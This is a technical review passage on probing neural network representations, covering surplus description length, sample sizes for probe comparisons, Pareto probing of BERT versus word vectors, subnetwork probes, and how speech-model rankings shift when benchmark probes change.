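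The surplus description lengths from this experiment are less reliable than the order of the layers. The paper reports a surplus of 2,765 for layer 1, but by definition it must be at least the codelength minus 0.1 per label, or about 5,165 (52,649 − 47,484). The surpluses for the other two layers are also below their minimums, so the codelengths and surpluses were probably not on the same scale. The MNIST figures do fit the definition.

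Choosing a target requires assumptions, because the target must be reachable and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a real task. If the target is too low, every surplus is infinite. For example, no probe can reach zero loss if annotators label the same case differently. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target, which guarantees that at least one predictor can reach it. For practical applications, they suggest basing the target on the system's requirements, such as 80% accuracy.

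Improvement beyond the target also counts for nothing, which can decide the ranking. With a target of 0.4 bits, C has a surplus of 0 and D a surplus of 60 bits, so C wins. With a target of 0.1, D's surplus is 90 bits and C's is infinite, because C keeps using 0.3 bits more than the target for every label. The ranking now depends on how good a probe the researcher wants rather than on how many labels the researcher collected. This is an improvement because the purpose of the comparison can justify a target, whereas dataset size is often an accident. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both measures still depend on the training procedure and the probe's architecture, and they recommend that benchmarks specify a standard probe along with the task and the target.

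### How many labels a comparison needs

Where two loss curves cross, the ranking reverses, even if every loss is measured perfectly. With too few examples, rankings can also change by chance. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to estimate how much data a researcher needs to distinguish two representations or two probes.

Their method starts with a small pilot study, which gives two scores, $R_1$ and $R_2$. They then ask for enough training data to keep each score within half the gap of the best that its probe family could achieve. For accuracy and a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible probes, a standard bound from learning theory gives

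$$n = \frac{8 \ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1 - R_2)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, which they set at one in a hundred million. Halving the gap means collecting four times as much data.

The formula is sound, but Zhu and colleagues put the wrong number into it. For a probe with $D + 1$ weights of 32 bits each, they take $|\mathcal{F}|$ to be $2^{32} \times (D+1)$, but the number of possible combinations is $(2^{32})^{D+1}$. For a representation of 768 numbers and a gap of 13.13 points, they recommend 22,263 training examples, whereas the correct count gives about 7.9 million. Their recommendations therefore lack the guarantee that the theory was supposed to provide and rest on experiments instead.

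In those experiments, Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong, and aimed for a power of at least 0.8. To distinguish BERT from GloVe (fixed word vectors, averaged over the sentence) on whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, they needed 4,096 test sentences and 16,384 training sentences. A quarter of that was not enough. On a task about swapped words, 256 test sentences and 1,024 training sentences were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy that they had damaged by training it on scrambled text.

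The recommended sample sizes were large enough in both cases but very unstable. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,315 to 4,600,037 training examples, depending on the size of the pilot, although 16,384 were enough. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so when the gap is small, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the recommendation. Power tests on growing samples seem a better guide than the formula.

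Some differences between probes may be too small to be worth detecting. When Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with an MLP of 20 hidden units on BERT and the swapped-words task, about 65,600 training sentences were too few to show a difference. The formula recommended as many as 7.8 million examples, but they say that such a comparison has "collapsed" and that the recommendation is then meaningless. The same two probes did differ on the task of predicting sentence length. Their method cannot compare scores on two different tasks, because McNemar's test requires results from both probes on the same examples.

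## How the probe makes a task look easy or hard

McNemar's test cannot compare two tasks, but researchers often compare them informally. A probe's score combines several kinds of difficulty, some of which have nothing to do with the network. So if probes on a network score 97% for one property and 89% for another, the network does not necessarily represent the first property better.

### Three kinds of difficulty

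The labels may be hard to predict from the raw sentence, even with unlimited computation, because annotators made mistakes or because the sentence does not determine the label. The remaining uncertainty is $H(T \mid S)$, where $T$ is the label and $S$ is the sentence.

The labels may also be hard to predict from a representation $R$ because the network has discarded something relevant. This difficulty, $H(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than $H(T \mid S)$, and the two are equal if the sentence can be recovered from the representation.

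Apparent difficulty is how hard the task looks from the scores of a particular probe family, trained on a particular dataset. If $L$ is the trained probe's expected loss on new examples and $\mathcal{V}$ is the probe family, then

$$L = \underbrace{H(T \mid S)}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{H(T \mid R) - H(T \mid S)}_{\text{lost by the network}} + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) - H(T \mid R)}_{\text{out of the family's reach}} + \underbrace{L - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)}_{\text{missed in training}}$$

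None of the four terms can be negative, and researchers observe only their sum. Four very different situations can therefore produce the same loss of 1 bit:

| Task and probe | Labels | Lost by the network | Out of reach | Missed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from coin flips, any probe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of $a$ and $b$, network keeps only $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR, network keeps $a$ and $b$, linear probe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
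| XOR, network adds $ab$, linear probe still at its all-zero starting weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find out where a loss comes from. More training data reduces the loss from patterns the probe could have learned but didn't. A larger probe family can capture more patterns, although it may need more data to do so. Neither change reduces the loss from labels that are random, such as coin flips.

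*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) defines a dataset as difficult for a family of models if it contains little information that the family can use. The paper's experiments fine-tuned whole networks instead of training probes on frozen ones, but the definition works for both. BERT could use more information in SNLI than in MultiNLI, although both datasets pose the same task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Difficulty therefore depends on the examples as well as on the task and the model family.

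Ethayarajh and colleagues also score single examples. If $g'$ is the model trained with the input and $g$ the model trained without it, the score of an example is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

An example's score is the number of bits by which seeing the input raises the log probability of the right label. A negative score means that the model would have done better without the input. On SNLI, different models' scores had correlations above 0.80, so the models largely agreed on which examples were hard. On CoLA, where the task is to say whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. Some of the examples with the lowest scores were hard because they were mislabelled.

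When the input carries no information about the label, usable information is always zero bits, while a good model's accuracy equals the share of the most common label, which varies between datasets. But the maximum number of bits also varies, from 1 for a task with two labels, such as CoLA, to 1.58 for a task with three. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that CoLA seems harder for BERT than either inference dataset, but part of that difference may come from the number of labels. Dividing by the label entropy would remove this effect.

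### Why 97% and 89% are not comparable

The two percentages in the opening example are close to real results. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging, and their default bilinear probe scored 89.0% on dependency edges, a task that requires finding the word each word depends on. For several reasons, the higher tagging score doesn't establish that ELMo encodes parts of speech better than dependency edges.

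Tasks have different baselines because always guessing the most common label is more accurate on some tasks than on others. Suppose 95% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are "no". A probe with 97% accuracy then makes only 40% fewer errors than always answering "no". On a yes-or-no task with equally common labels, a probe with 89% accuracy makes 78% fewer errors than always giving the same answer.

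The number of classes also affects how hard a task looks, though not always in the expected direction. Part-of-speech tagging has 45 possible answers, while predicting an edge has as many as there are words in the sentence. Random guessing is right about 2% of the time for tagging and 5% of the time for an edge in a 20-word sentence, so tagging is the harder task by this measure.

Word lookup has a larger effect. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, also on the Penn Treebank, a table of each word's most frequent tag was right about 90% of the time. The linear probe, at 97.2%, makes a little over 70% fewer errors than the table. No such table exists for dependency edges, because the answer is a position in the sentence, and "dog" may depend on the third word in one sentence and on the ninth in another.

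The probes also differed. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes, with two hidden layers and dropout, scored 97.4% on tags and 94.7% on edges. The gap between the tasks shrank from 8.2 points to 2.7 on the same representation, so most of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the bilinear probe.

Selectivity does not make the tasks comparable either. It was 26.0 for the linear probe on tagging and 6.6 for the bilinear probe on edges, but the tagging control task requires the probe to memorise one of 45 labels for each word, while the edge control task requires only one of three behaviours.

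Belinkov raises the same problem with a single score: is 87.8 high or low? He lists the baselines that researchers use, such as the majority label, static word vectors and networks with random weights. He also lists "skylines", estimates of the best possible score, which may come from human performance, the best published system, or a model trained for the task without the restriction to frozen representations. A score can then be expressed as a share of the distance between baseline and skyline:

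$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{skyline} - \text{baseline}}$$

The choice of baseline heavily affects how much of the gap between baseline and skyline a probe appears to close. If the skyline for tagging is 98%, a probe that scores 97.2% closes 90% of the gap when the baseline is word lookup, at 90%. It closes 53% when the baseline is Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, at 96.3%.

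### Pareto probing

All these comparisons use one probe per task. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes of different complexity on each representation and reporting the whole trade-off between complexity and accuracy. They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own. Every representation ties in theory if researchers look only for the most accurate probe. Looking only for the simplest probe ranks a vector that identifies the word highest, because a very simple probe cannot use much else.

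One of the three main measures of probe complexity is the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix $W$, which is the number of independent directions of the representation that the probe reads. Building $W$ as the product of two matrices with an inner dimension of $r$ caps the rank at $r$. The rank cannot exceed the number of classes.

The nuclear norm also takes account of how strongly the probe uses each direction. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which are the factors by which $W$ stretches its input along independent directions:

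$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$, where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler probe. Which of two probes is simpler can depend on whether simplicity is measured by rank or by nuclear norm. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 3 has rank 1 and nuclear norm 3, while a matrix with two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1, has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2.

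(Pimentel and colleagues describe the squared nuclear norm as the penalty that follows from a normal prior on the weights, which would connect it to codelength. That is a slip. A normal prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which is ordinary weight decay. For the matrix with two directions, the squared nuclear norm is 4 and the sum of squares is 2. The experiments don't depend on this.)

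Label shuffling can measure the complexity of any kind of probe. Pimentel and colleagues shuffle the training labels, train the probe on them, and use its accuracy on those same examples as its complexity. A probe that can memorise everything scores 1. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, and the score comes from the training data rather than new sentences. In a second version, they also shuffle the word order, which removes the sentence structure that a contextual network would otherwise pick up.

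Label shuffling has a weakness that Pimentel and colleagues do not discuss. FastText gives "the" the same vector every time, so a probe must give every occurrence the same label. At best, it is right only where the shuffled label is the most common one for "the". BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a large probe can memorise each label separately. The same MLP can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, which helps fastText in the comparison.

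### From the frontier to the hypervolume

A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. If one representation's frontier lies above another's at every level, that representation is better whatever limit the researcher sets on probe complexity. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on that limit.

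The Pareto hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number, the area under it. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. Representation E has two optimal probes, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6 and one with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.8. Representation F has a single optimal probe, with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.7. The best available accuracy for E is 0.6 between complexities 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.8 from there on:

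$$\text{E: } (0.6 - 0.2) \times 0.6 + (1 - 0.6) \times 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56$$

$$\text{F: } (1 - 0.1) \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

F wins, although its best probe is ten points less accurate than E's.

The hypervolume determines how much extra accuracy makes up for extra complexity. If F's probe had a complexity of 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would need an accuracy of 0.79 to keep the same hypervolume. This trade-off comes from the units on the complexity axis, not from anything about language or networks, and it would be different on a logarithmic axis.

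The end of the axis matters just as much. If complexity ran from 0 to 2, and we divided the areas by 2 to keep them below 1, E would score 0.68 and F 0.665. The ranking reverses once the axis extends beyond 1.7. Rank and shuffled accuracy have natural limits, but the nuclear norm has none. Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400 for their labelling tasks and at 700 for parsing. *APEX* (2026), which uses hypervolumes to compare image generators trained for several goals at once, notes that they similarly depend on the reference point from which the area is measured. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

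### Word vectors against BERT

The experiments covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each representation, language and labelling task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, half with a norm penalty and half with a limit on rank, and 50 MLP probes with up to five hidden layers. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, trainable one-hot vectors and fixed random vectors.

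They also measured the accuracy of word lookup, giving unknown words the most common label overall. It appears here beside the hypervolumes:

| Part of speech | Lookup | BERT, norm | fastText, norm | One-hot, norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 86% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| English | 86% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 87% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
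| Marathi | 72% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Turkish | 83% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominated BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, meaning that at least one of them was more accurate than BERT at every norm. Neither dominated BERT alone. One-hot vectors have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages, so their frontier cannot lie above BERT's everywhere.

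Pimentel and colleagues say the results for rank show a similar trend, but the order of BERT and fastText changes. Under rank, BERT has the larger hypervolume in Basque and Finnish, and fastText keeps a lead of only 0.01 in Turkish. In English, RoBERTa trails BERT by 0.04 under the norm and leads it by 0.01 under rank. The size of a network's activations may explain some of this, because it affects the norm that a probe needs but not the rank.

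A simpler explanation for the success of the one-hot vectors is that training can adjust each word's vector until it stores the word's usual tag, while the penalty applies only to $W$. Training can also lengthen the vectors and shrink $W$ in proportion, so in principle a probe on one-hot vectors could match the lookup table with the norm of $W$ close to zero. With 10,000 words and 300 numbers per word, for example, training would fit three million numbers that the complexity measure does not count.

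The fixed random vectors offer a check, since they also identify the word but cannot adapt. Under the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors beat them by 0.08 to 0.27 in hypervolume on parts of speech. When complexity is measured by label shuffling, which also counts anything the word vectors memorise, the two tie in English and the random vectors lead by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other languages. The probes also change from linear to MLP between the two measures, which complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that much of the one-hot vectors' apparent simplicity came from learning that the nuclear norm did not count. The objection doesn't apply to fastText, whose vectors stayed fixed while the probe trained.

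### Do easy tasks hide the differences?

Pimentel and colleagues found that small probes were about as accurate as large ones, so there was hardly any trade-off between size and accuracy. They attribute this to the tasks being too easy, since a lookup table already gets most parts of speech right. They call such tasks "toyish" and argue that researchers should use harder ones, such as full dependency parsing.

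Their parser passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix $M$ then scores every pair, and a softmax over all the words in the sentence turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{head of } j \text{ is } i) \propto \exp\big(h_i^{\text{head}} \cdot M \cdot h_j^{\text{dep}}\big)$$

Standard parsers of this design also include an LSTM, but Pimentel and colleagues removed it so that information about context had to come from the representation. Accuracy is the share of words for which the parser finds the right head. For the shuffled version, they permuted the heads within each sentence.

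In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 and fastText's 0.40. The random vectors reached 0.39 and the one-hot vectors 0.32. In Marathi, however, BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27. This is BERT's lead over fastText on all three tasks, with label shuffling as the measure of complexity:

| Language | Part of speech | Dependency label | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
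| English | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Marathi | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Turkish | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Pimentel and colleagues would expect the lead to grow from left to right, and it does in four of the five languages, all but Marathi, though only slightly at the last step in Turkish. Their general conclusion, that contextual representations encode much more syntax, is well supported for English, Finnish and Basque but poorly for Marathi.

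Parsing separates BERT from fastText because a word's head depends on the rest of the sentence, and only BERT's vectors carry information about that. Parsing's difficulty is probably not what makes it useful, since predicting coin flips is as hard as a task can be and would show no difference between the two models. A task is good for comparing two representations when the thing that distinguishes them affects the answer.

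Part of the problem is also that gains are measured in accuracy points. Lookup gets 14% of English parts of speech and 32% of dependency labels wrong, so no representation can gain more than 14 points over it on the first task or 32 on the second. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, BERT's advantage in English was already large on both tasks as a share of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues applied to part-of-speech tagging, also isolates what lookup cannot solve. An easy task can therefore still be informative if models are compared on what the baseline gets wrong.

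### The family and the trained probe

Rank, norm and label shuffling give conflicting results partly because they describe different things. Pimentel and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a model family, which covers every function the architecture could express, from the complexity of a trained probe with its particular weights. They also distinguish a family's capacity, which sets hard limits on what it can represent, from its bias, which makes training more likely to produce some functions than others.

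Limiting the rank of a probe's matrix reduces the capacity of the probe family. A nuclear norm penalty does not change the capacity, since every matrix is still allowed, but it biases training towards matrices with a smaller nuclear norm. The complexity axis shows the norm of the trained probe. Label shuffling estimates how much a family could memorise with the given training settings, but does not describe the probe trained on the real labels.

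An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units may count as simple by one measure and complex by another. When trained on real part-of-speech labels, it may learn an almost linear rule, which makes it simple by a measure of the trained probe. The same MLP may also be able to memorise nearly all of the labels after they are shuffled, which makes it complex by the label-shuffling measure, even though it never used that capacity on the real labels. Label shuffling is more relevant to someone who suspects that a probe has memorised the task, while a measure of the trained probe is more relevant to someone studying how the network encodes a property.

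Measures from learning theory also differ in the inputs they consider. Rademacher complexity measures how well a probe family can fit random labels on the actual inputs, much as label shuffling does. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, with the points chosen to make this as easy as possible. A probe family can therefore have a high VC dimension and still memorise poorly on the vectors that a real network produces. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring a probe's complexity a very open problem, and ask researchers who introduce a measure to state which of these things it captures.

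### Deleting weights instead of adding them

Every probe discussed so far adds new weights, which may learn the task themselves. Belinkov describes methods that add no weights, such as reading a sentence's syntax directly from a network's attention weights. He suggests placing these methods at the simple end of the complexity axis, although the parsing algorithm they rely on has some complexity of its own.

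Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, keep the network's weights as they are and look for a subset that can do the task when they set the rest to zero. They multiply each weight in BERT's encoder, or each group of weights, by a mask $Z$ between 0 and 1. They put a classification layer on top and train the masks and this layer together, minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\, \phi * Z),\, y)\big] + \lambda R$$

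$D$ is the training data, $f$ is the network with its classification layer, $L$ is the loss, $\phi$ are BERT's fixed weights, and $R$ is the expected share of masks that are not zero. During training, each mask is sampled from a smooth distribution that is stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped at 0 and 1, so that masks can be exactly 0 or 1 and gradient descent still works. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses the same method to search for subnetworks, rounds the finished masks to 0 or 1 with a threshold.

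Cao and colleagues compared this with an MLP probe on normal BERT, on BERT with random encoder weights, and on BERT with random word vectors as well:

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
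| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe is more accurate than the MLP on trained BERT in all three tasks, by ten points in parsing. Cao and colleagues also say that it is less able to learn the tasks on its own, because it does worse on random networks. It does clearly worse only on named entities when everything is random. On parts of speech, it does slightly better than the MLP on both random networks, and on parsing with a random encoder the two are almost level. In all three tasks, the gap between trained BERT and the random encoder is wider with the subnetwork probe, at 33 points against 23 for parsing.

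They measured each probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to send it. The subnetwork probe needs one bit per mask. BERT has 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768, so a mask for each whole matrix takes 72 bits, a mask for each neuron about 55,000, and a mask for each weight about 42 million. They varied the MLP's complexity by limiting the rank of its hidden layer and counted between 1 and 32 bits per weight. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every complexity. On parts of speech and parsing, it did well with 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits.

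The 72-bit figure leaves out the classification layer, which is also trained and has about 13,000 weights for 17 tags. The MLP has the same uncounted layer, so the omission does not directly favour either probe, but it means that the 72-bit subnetwork for tagging amounts to a linear probe plus a choice of which matrices to keep.

The MLP is also at a disadvantage at low complexity. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(UV^\top x))$ before the classification layer, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each. With $r = 1$, every word's vector becomes a multiple of the same vector $u$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the multiple and leaves only its sign. The classification layer then receives one of two possible vectors for every word, so it can predict at most two tags. A linear probe without the MLP would do much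 better, and would count as zero bits by the same measure. The MLP curve therefore collapses partly because of how Cao and colleagues simplified the MLP. The subnetwork probe also does better at full size, where this problem does not arise.

An ordinary probe measures what BERT's unmodified activations contain. Removing weights changes what the network computes, so this method's score indicates what BERT's weights can do after some deletions, which may differ. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone taught a trained image classifier new tasks, so a mask can add abilities as well as reveal existing ones. Their best evidence against this happening in BERT is where the surviving weights were. In trained BERT, they were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for named entities. With a random encoder, they were spread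 evenly.

### Plotting the whole curve

Testing four representations on three tasks, with two kinds of probe and 50 settings for each kind, requires training 1,200 probes. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) presents Probe-Ably, a program that trains such a set automatically and plots accuracy and selectivity against complexity. It measures complexity by the nuclear norm for linear probes and by the number of weights for MLPs.

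They recommend comparing trends across the whole range of probe complexities and trusting a difference between representations more if it holds throughout. They also recommend comparing representations of the same size where possible, because a shorter vector may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than it is. If selectivity starts to fall as the probe grows, the extra accuracy may come from memorisation.

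Two of Probe-Ably's defaults need care. It measures an MLP's complexity by its number of weights, but Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that this is a poor measure of how much an MLP can memorise. If the user does not supply a control task, Probe-Ably gives each example a random label. Selectivity is then accuracy above a fixed baseline, so it would not fall when a large probe began to memorise. Ferreira and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's control task in their own demonstration, on parts of speech in the layers of BERT.

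## Whether rankings of speech, sentence and image models survive a change of probe

Ferreira and colleagues' advice to compare representations under many probes also applies to whole rankings. Researchers can rank a set of models with one probe, rank them again with another, and measure how well the two orders match. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where model $i$ moves by $d_i$ places,

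$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation has a minimum of −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of nine models start out identical, swapping two neighbours in one of them lowers the correlation by less than 0.02, while moving the first model to last place lowers it by 0.6.

### Nine speech models and two sets of probes

SUPERB, a widely used benchmark for speech models, assigns one probe to each task, usually a simple one. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, replaced these probes to see whether the rankings would change. They extended the study later that year in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*. They write the score that SUPERB gives a frozen network $\phi$ on task $T$ as

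$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_T} E_T(f \circ \phi)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_T$ is the probe family that the benchmark has chosen for the task and $E_T$ is the error on the test set. A benchmark that did not favour one family would search through the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all families. With a capacity limit, where $\mathcal{C}$ contains every probe that respects it, the score becomes

$$\min_{\mathcal{F} \in \mathcal{P}} \; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{C}} E_T(f \circ \phi)$$

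Nobody can compute this, because it would mean training every known kind of probe on every network. But the limit is needed, because without it the formula, read literally, gives a perfect score to any network that never maps two test recordings with different labels to the same activations, since some function will then fit the whole test set. SUPERB lets researchers submit results with probes of their own choice, in one track with a capacity limit and one without, but neither track had any submissions when Zaiem and colleagues wrote their paper.

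They tested four families of models, each in a Base version with about 95 million weights and a Large version with about 316 million: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2vec. The ninth model was DistilHuBERT, a compressed copy of HuBERT Base with 23.5 million. These models came out between 2020 and 2022, so the study is no longer a guide to the best speech model, but it remains a detailed test of what a new probe does to a ranking. Every model turns a recording into one vector per 20 milliseconds. The first set of probes copies SUPERB's designs, and the second uses designs from the literature on each task:

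| Task | First probe | Second probe | Weights, first | Weights, second | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing read English (LibriSpeech) | LSTM | Conformer | 39.9M | 11.2M | 0.97 |
| Transcribing conversational English (Buckeye) | LSTM | ContextNet | 39.9M | 32.4M | 0.56 |
| Transcribing Welsh | LSTM | Two dense layers | 40.3M | 1.9M | 0.62 |
| Transcribing Basque | LSTM | Two dense layers | 40.3M | 1.9M | 0.15 |
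| Verifying a speaker's identity | X-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | 7.0M | 9.2M | 0.75 |
| Recognising one of 4 emotions | Linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 3,100 | 7.3M | 0.34 |
| Recognising one of 18 intents | Linear | LSTM | 13,800 | 42M | 0.66 |

(The sizes are for Base models. Zaiem and colleagues list the two linear probes' sizes the other way round, but 768 activations times 4 emotions is about 3,100.)

The linear probes average a recording's vectors over time before classifying it. The other probes read the vectors in sequence, except for the two dense layers, which handle each vector separately.

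LibriSpeech is the only task on which the order hardly changed, and it also held with a third probe, with a correlation of 0.98. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the models are overfitted to this dataset, because developers routinely include it in pretraining. The spread of the scores is a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. With both probes, all four Large models come first, then the four Base models, then DistilHuBERT. Even if the order within each group of four were random, the expected correlation would be 0.83.

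### Large models lose their lead

Emotion recognition produced the clearest reversals. These are the accuracies:

| Family | Base, linear | Large, linear | Base, ECAPA | Large, ECAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| HuBERT | 67.5 | 71.3 | 78.2 | 71.5 |
| WavLM | 67.1 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| Data2vec | 63.0 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

All four Large models beat their Base versions under the linear probe, but three of the four do worse than their Base versions under ECAPA. HuBERT Base gains almost 11 points from the switch to ECAPA, while HuBERT Large gains 0.2. The Data2vec reversal is too small to mean much, but the other two reversals are about 5 and 7 points.

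On intent recognition, all four Large models stay ahead of the Base models with the LSTM probe, but their average lead falls from 14.2 points to 3.3. Part of this drop is due to the ceiling effect that also complicates comparisons between tasks, because the Base models make fewer errors with the LSTM and there is less room for improvement. As a share of the Base models' errors, the lead still falls by more than half, from 33% to 15%.

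Zaiem and colleagues argue that benchmarks with small probes may have encouraged developers to build needlessly large models. They support this with a comparison on speaker verification. DistilHuBERT with ECAPA has an error rate of 2.85%, slightly better than WavLM Large with the x-vector probe (2.98%), although WavLM Large has more than 13 times as many weights. The smaller system also needs less than a third of the computation. (The measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.)

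They overstate the pattern in their longer paper, however, by claiming that Large models consistently outperform Base models under the first probes. In that paper's results, Wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large do worse than their Base versions on speaker verification, and HuBERT Large also does worse on Buckeye. The shorter paper's "almost always" is accurate. Across the seven tasks and four families, Large models do better in 25 of 28 comparisons with the first probes and 19 with the second. Emotion recognition accounts for half of the drop. Two of the other three lost comparisons are on Welsh and Basque, where the second probe is much smaller than the first, so a larger probe can't explain them.

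### What the probe achieves without a pretrained model

Zaiem and colleagues replaced the networks' activations with Mel spectrograms to find out how much the probes could do by themselves. A Mel spectrogram records the sound's energy in each frequency band over time, and is computed with a fixed formula, without any learning.

| Task | Spectrogram, first probe | Spectrogram, second probe | Nine models, first probe | Nine models, second probe |
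|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification, error | 9.28% | 3.41% | 5.20% | 2.78% |
| Emotion, accuracy | 48.5% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Intent, accuracy | 12.6% | 42.3% | 62.1% | 79.0% |

(The last two columns are averages.)

On speaker verification, replacing the x-vector probe with ECAPA removes 63% of the errors on spectrograms. Even without a pretrained model, ECAPA comes within half a point of WavLM Large with the x-vector probe. Most of DistilHuBERT's apparent improvement relative to WavLM Large therefore came from the probe.

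Two pretrained models, Data2vec Base (3.75%) and HuBERT Large (3.84%), do worse than spectrograms with ECAPA as the probe. This doesn't show that they have lost the information about who is speaking, because speech researchers developed ECAPA for hand-made features such as spectrograms, and it may suit those better than a network's activations.

Zaiem and colleagues say that pretrained models beat spectrograms in every other case, but their results contain one more exception. With the Conformer probe on LibriSpeech, spectrograms give a word error rate of 8.91%, while DistilHuBERT's is between 11.5% and 36.5%, depending on the test recordings and whether transcription uses a language model.

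The spectrogram results do support their broader point that a good score with a large probe still depends on the input. With the LSTM, the pretrained models still lead spectrograms by an average of almost 37 points on intent recognition. On emotion, the lead falls from 19 points to 7, which leaves much less room for differences between models.

### How firm the correlations are

Nine models are too few to measure rank agreement precisely. By the usual approximation (Fisher's transformation), a correlation of 0.34 from nine models is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8, and one of 0.75 with values from about 0.2 to 0.9. Only LibriSpeech has a narrow interval, about 0.86 to 0.99. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the models as independent draws, but eight of the nine come in pairs from four families. This uncertainty applies to conclusions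 about speech models in general, not to whether the rankings of these nine reversed, which they did if the differences are larger than the noise in training.

Zaiem and colleagues probably swapped the Spearman and Pearson correlations for emotion. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, of 0.22. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives 0.22 for Spearman and 0.34 for Pearson. Their other Spearman values match the published accuracies and error rates to within rounding.

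For Basque, almost all the disagreement comes from one model. Wav2vec 2.0 Large ranks first of nine with the LSTM and last with the dense layers, and removing it raises the correlation from 0.15 to 0.64. Five of the other models are within 0.8 points of each other under the LSTM, so their order means little.

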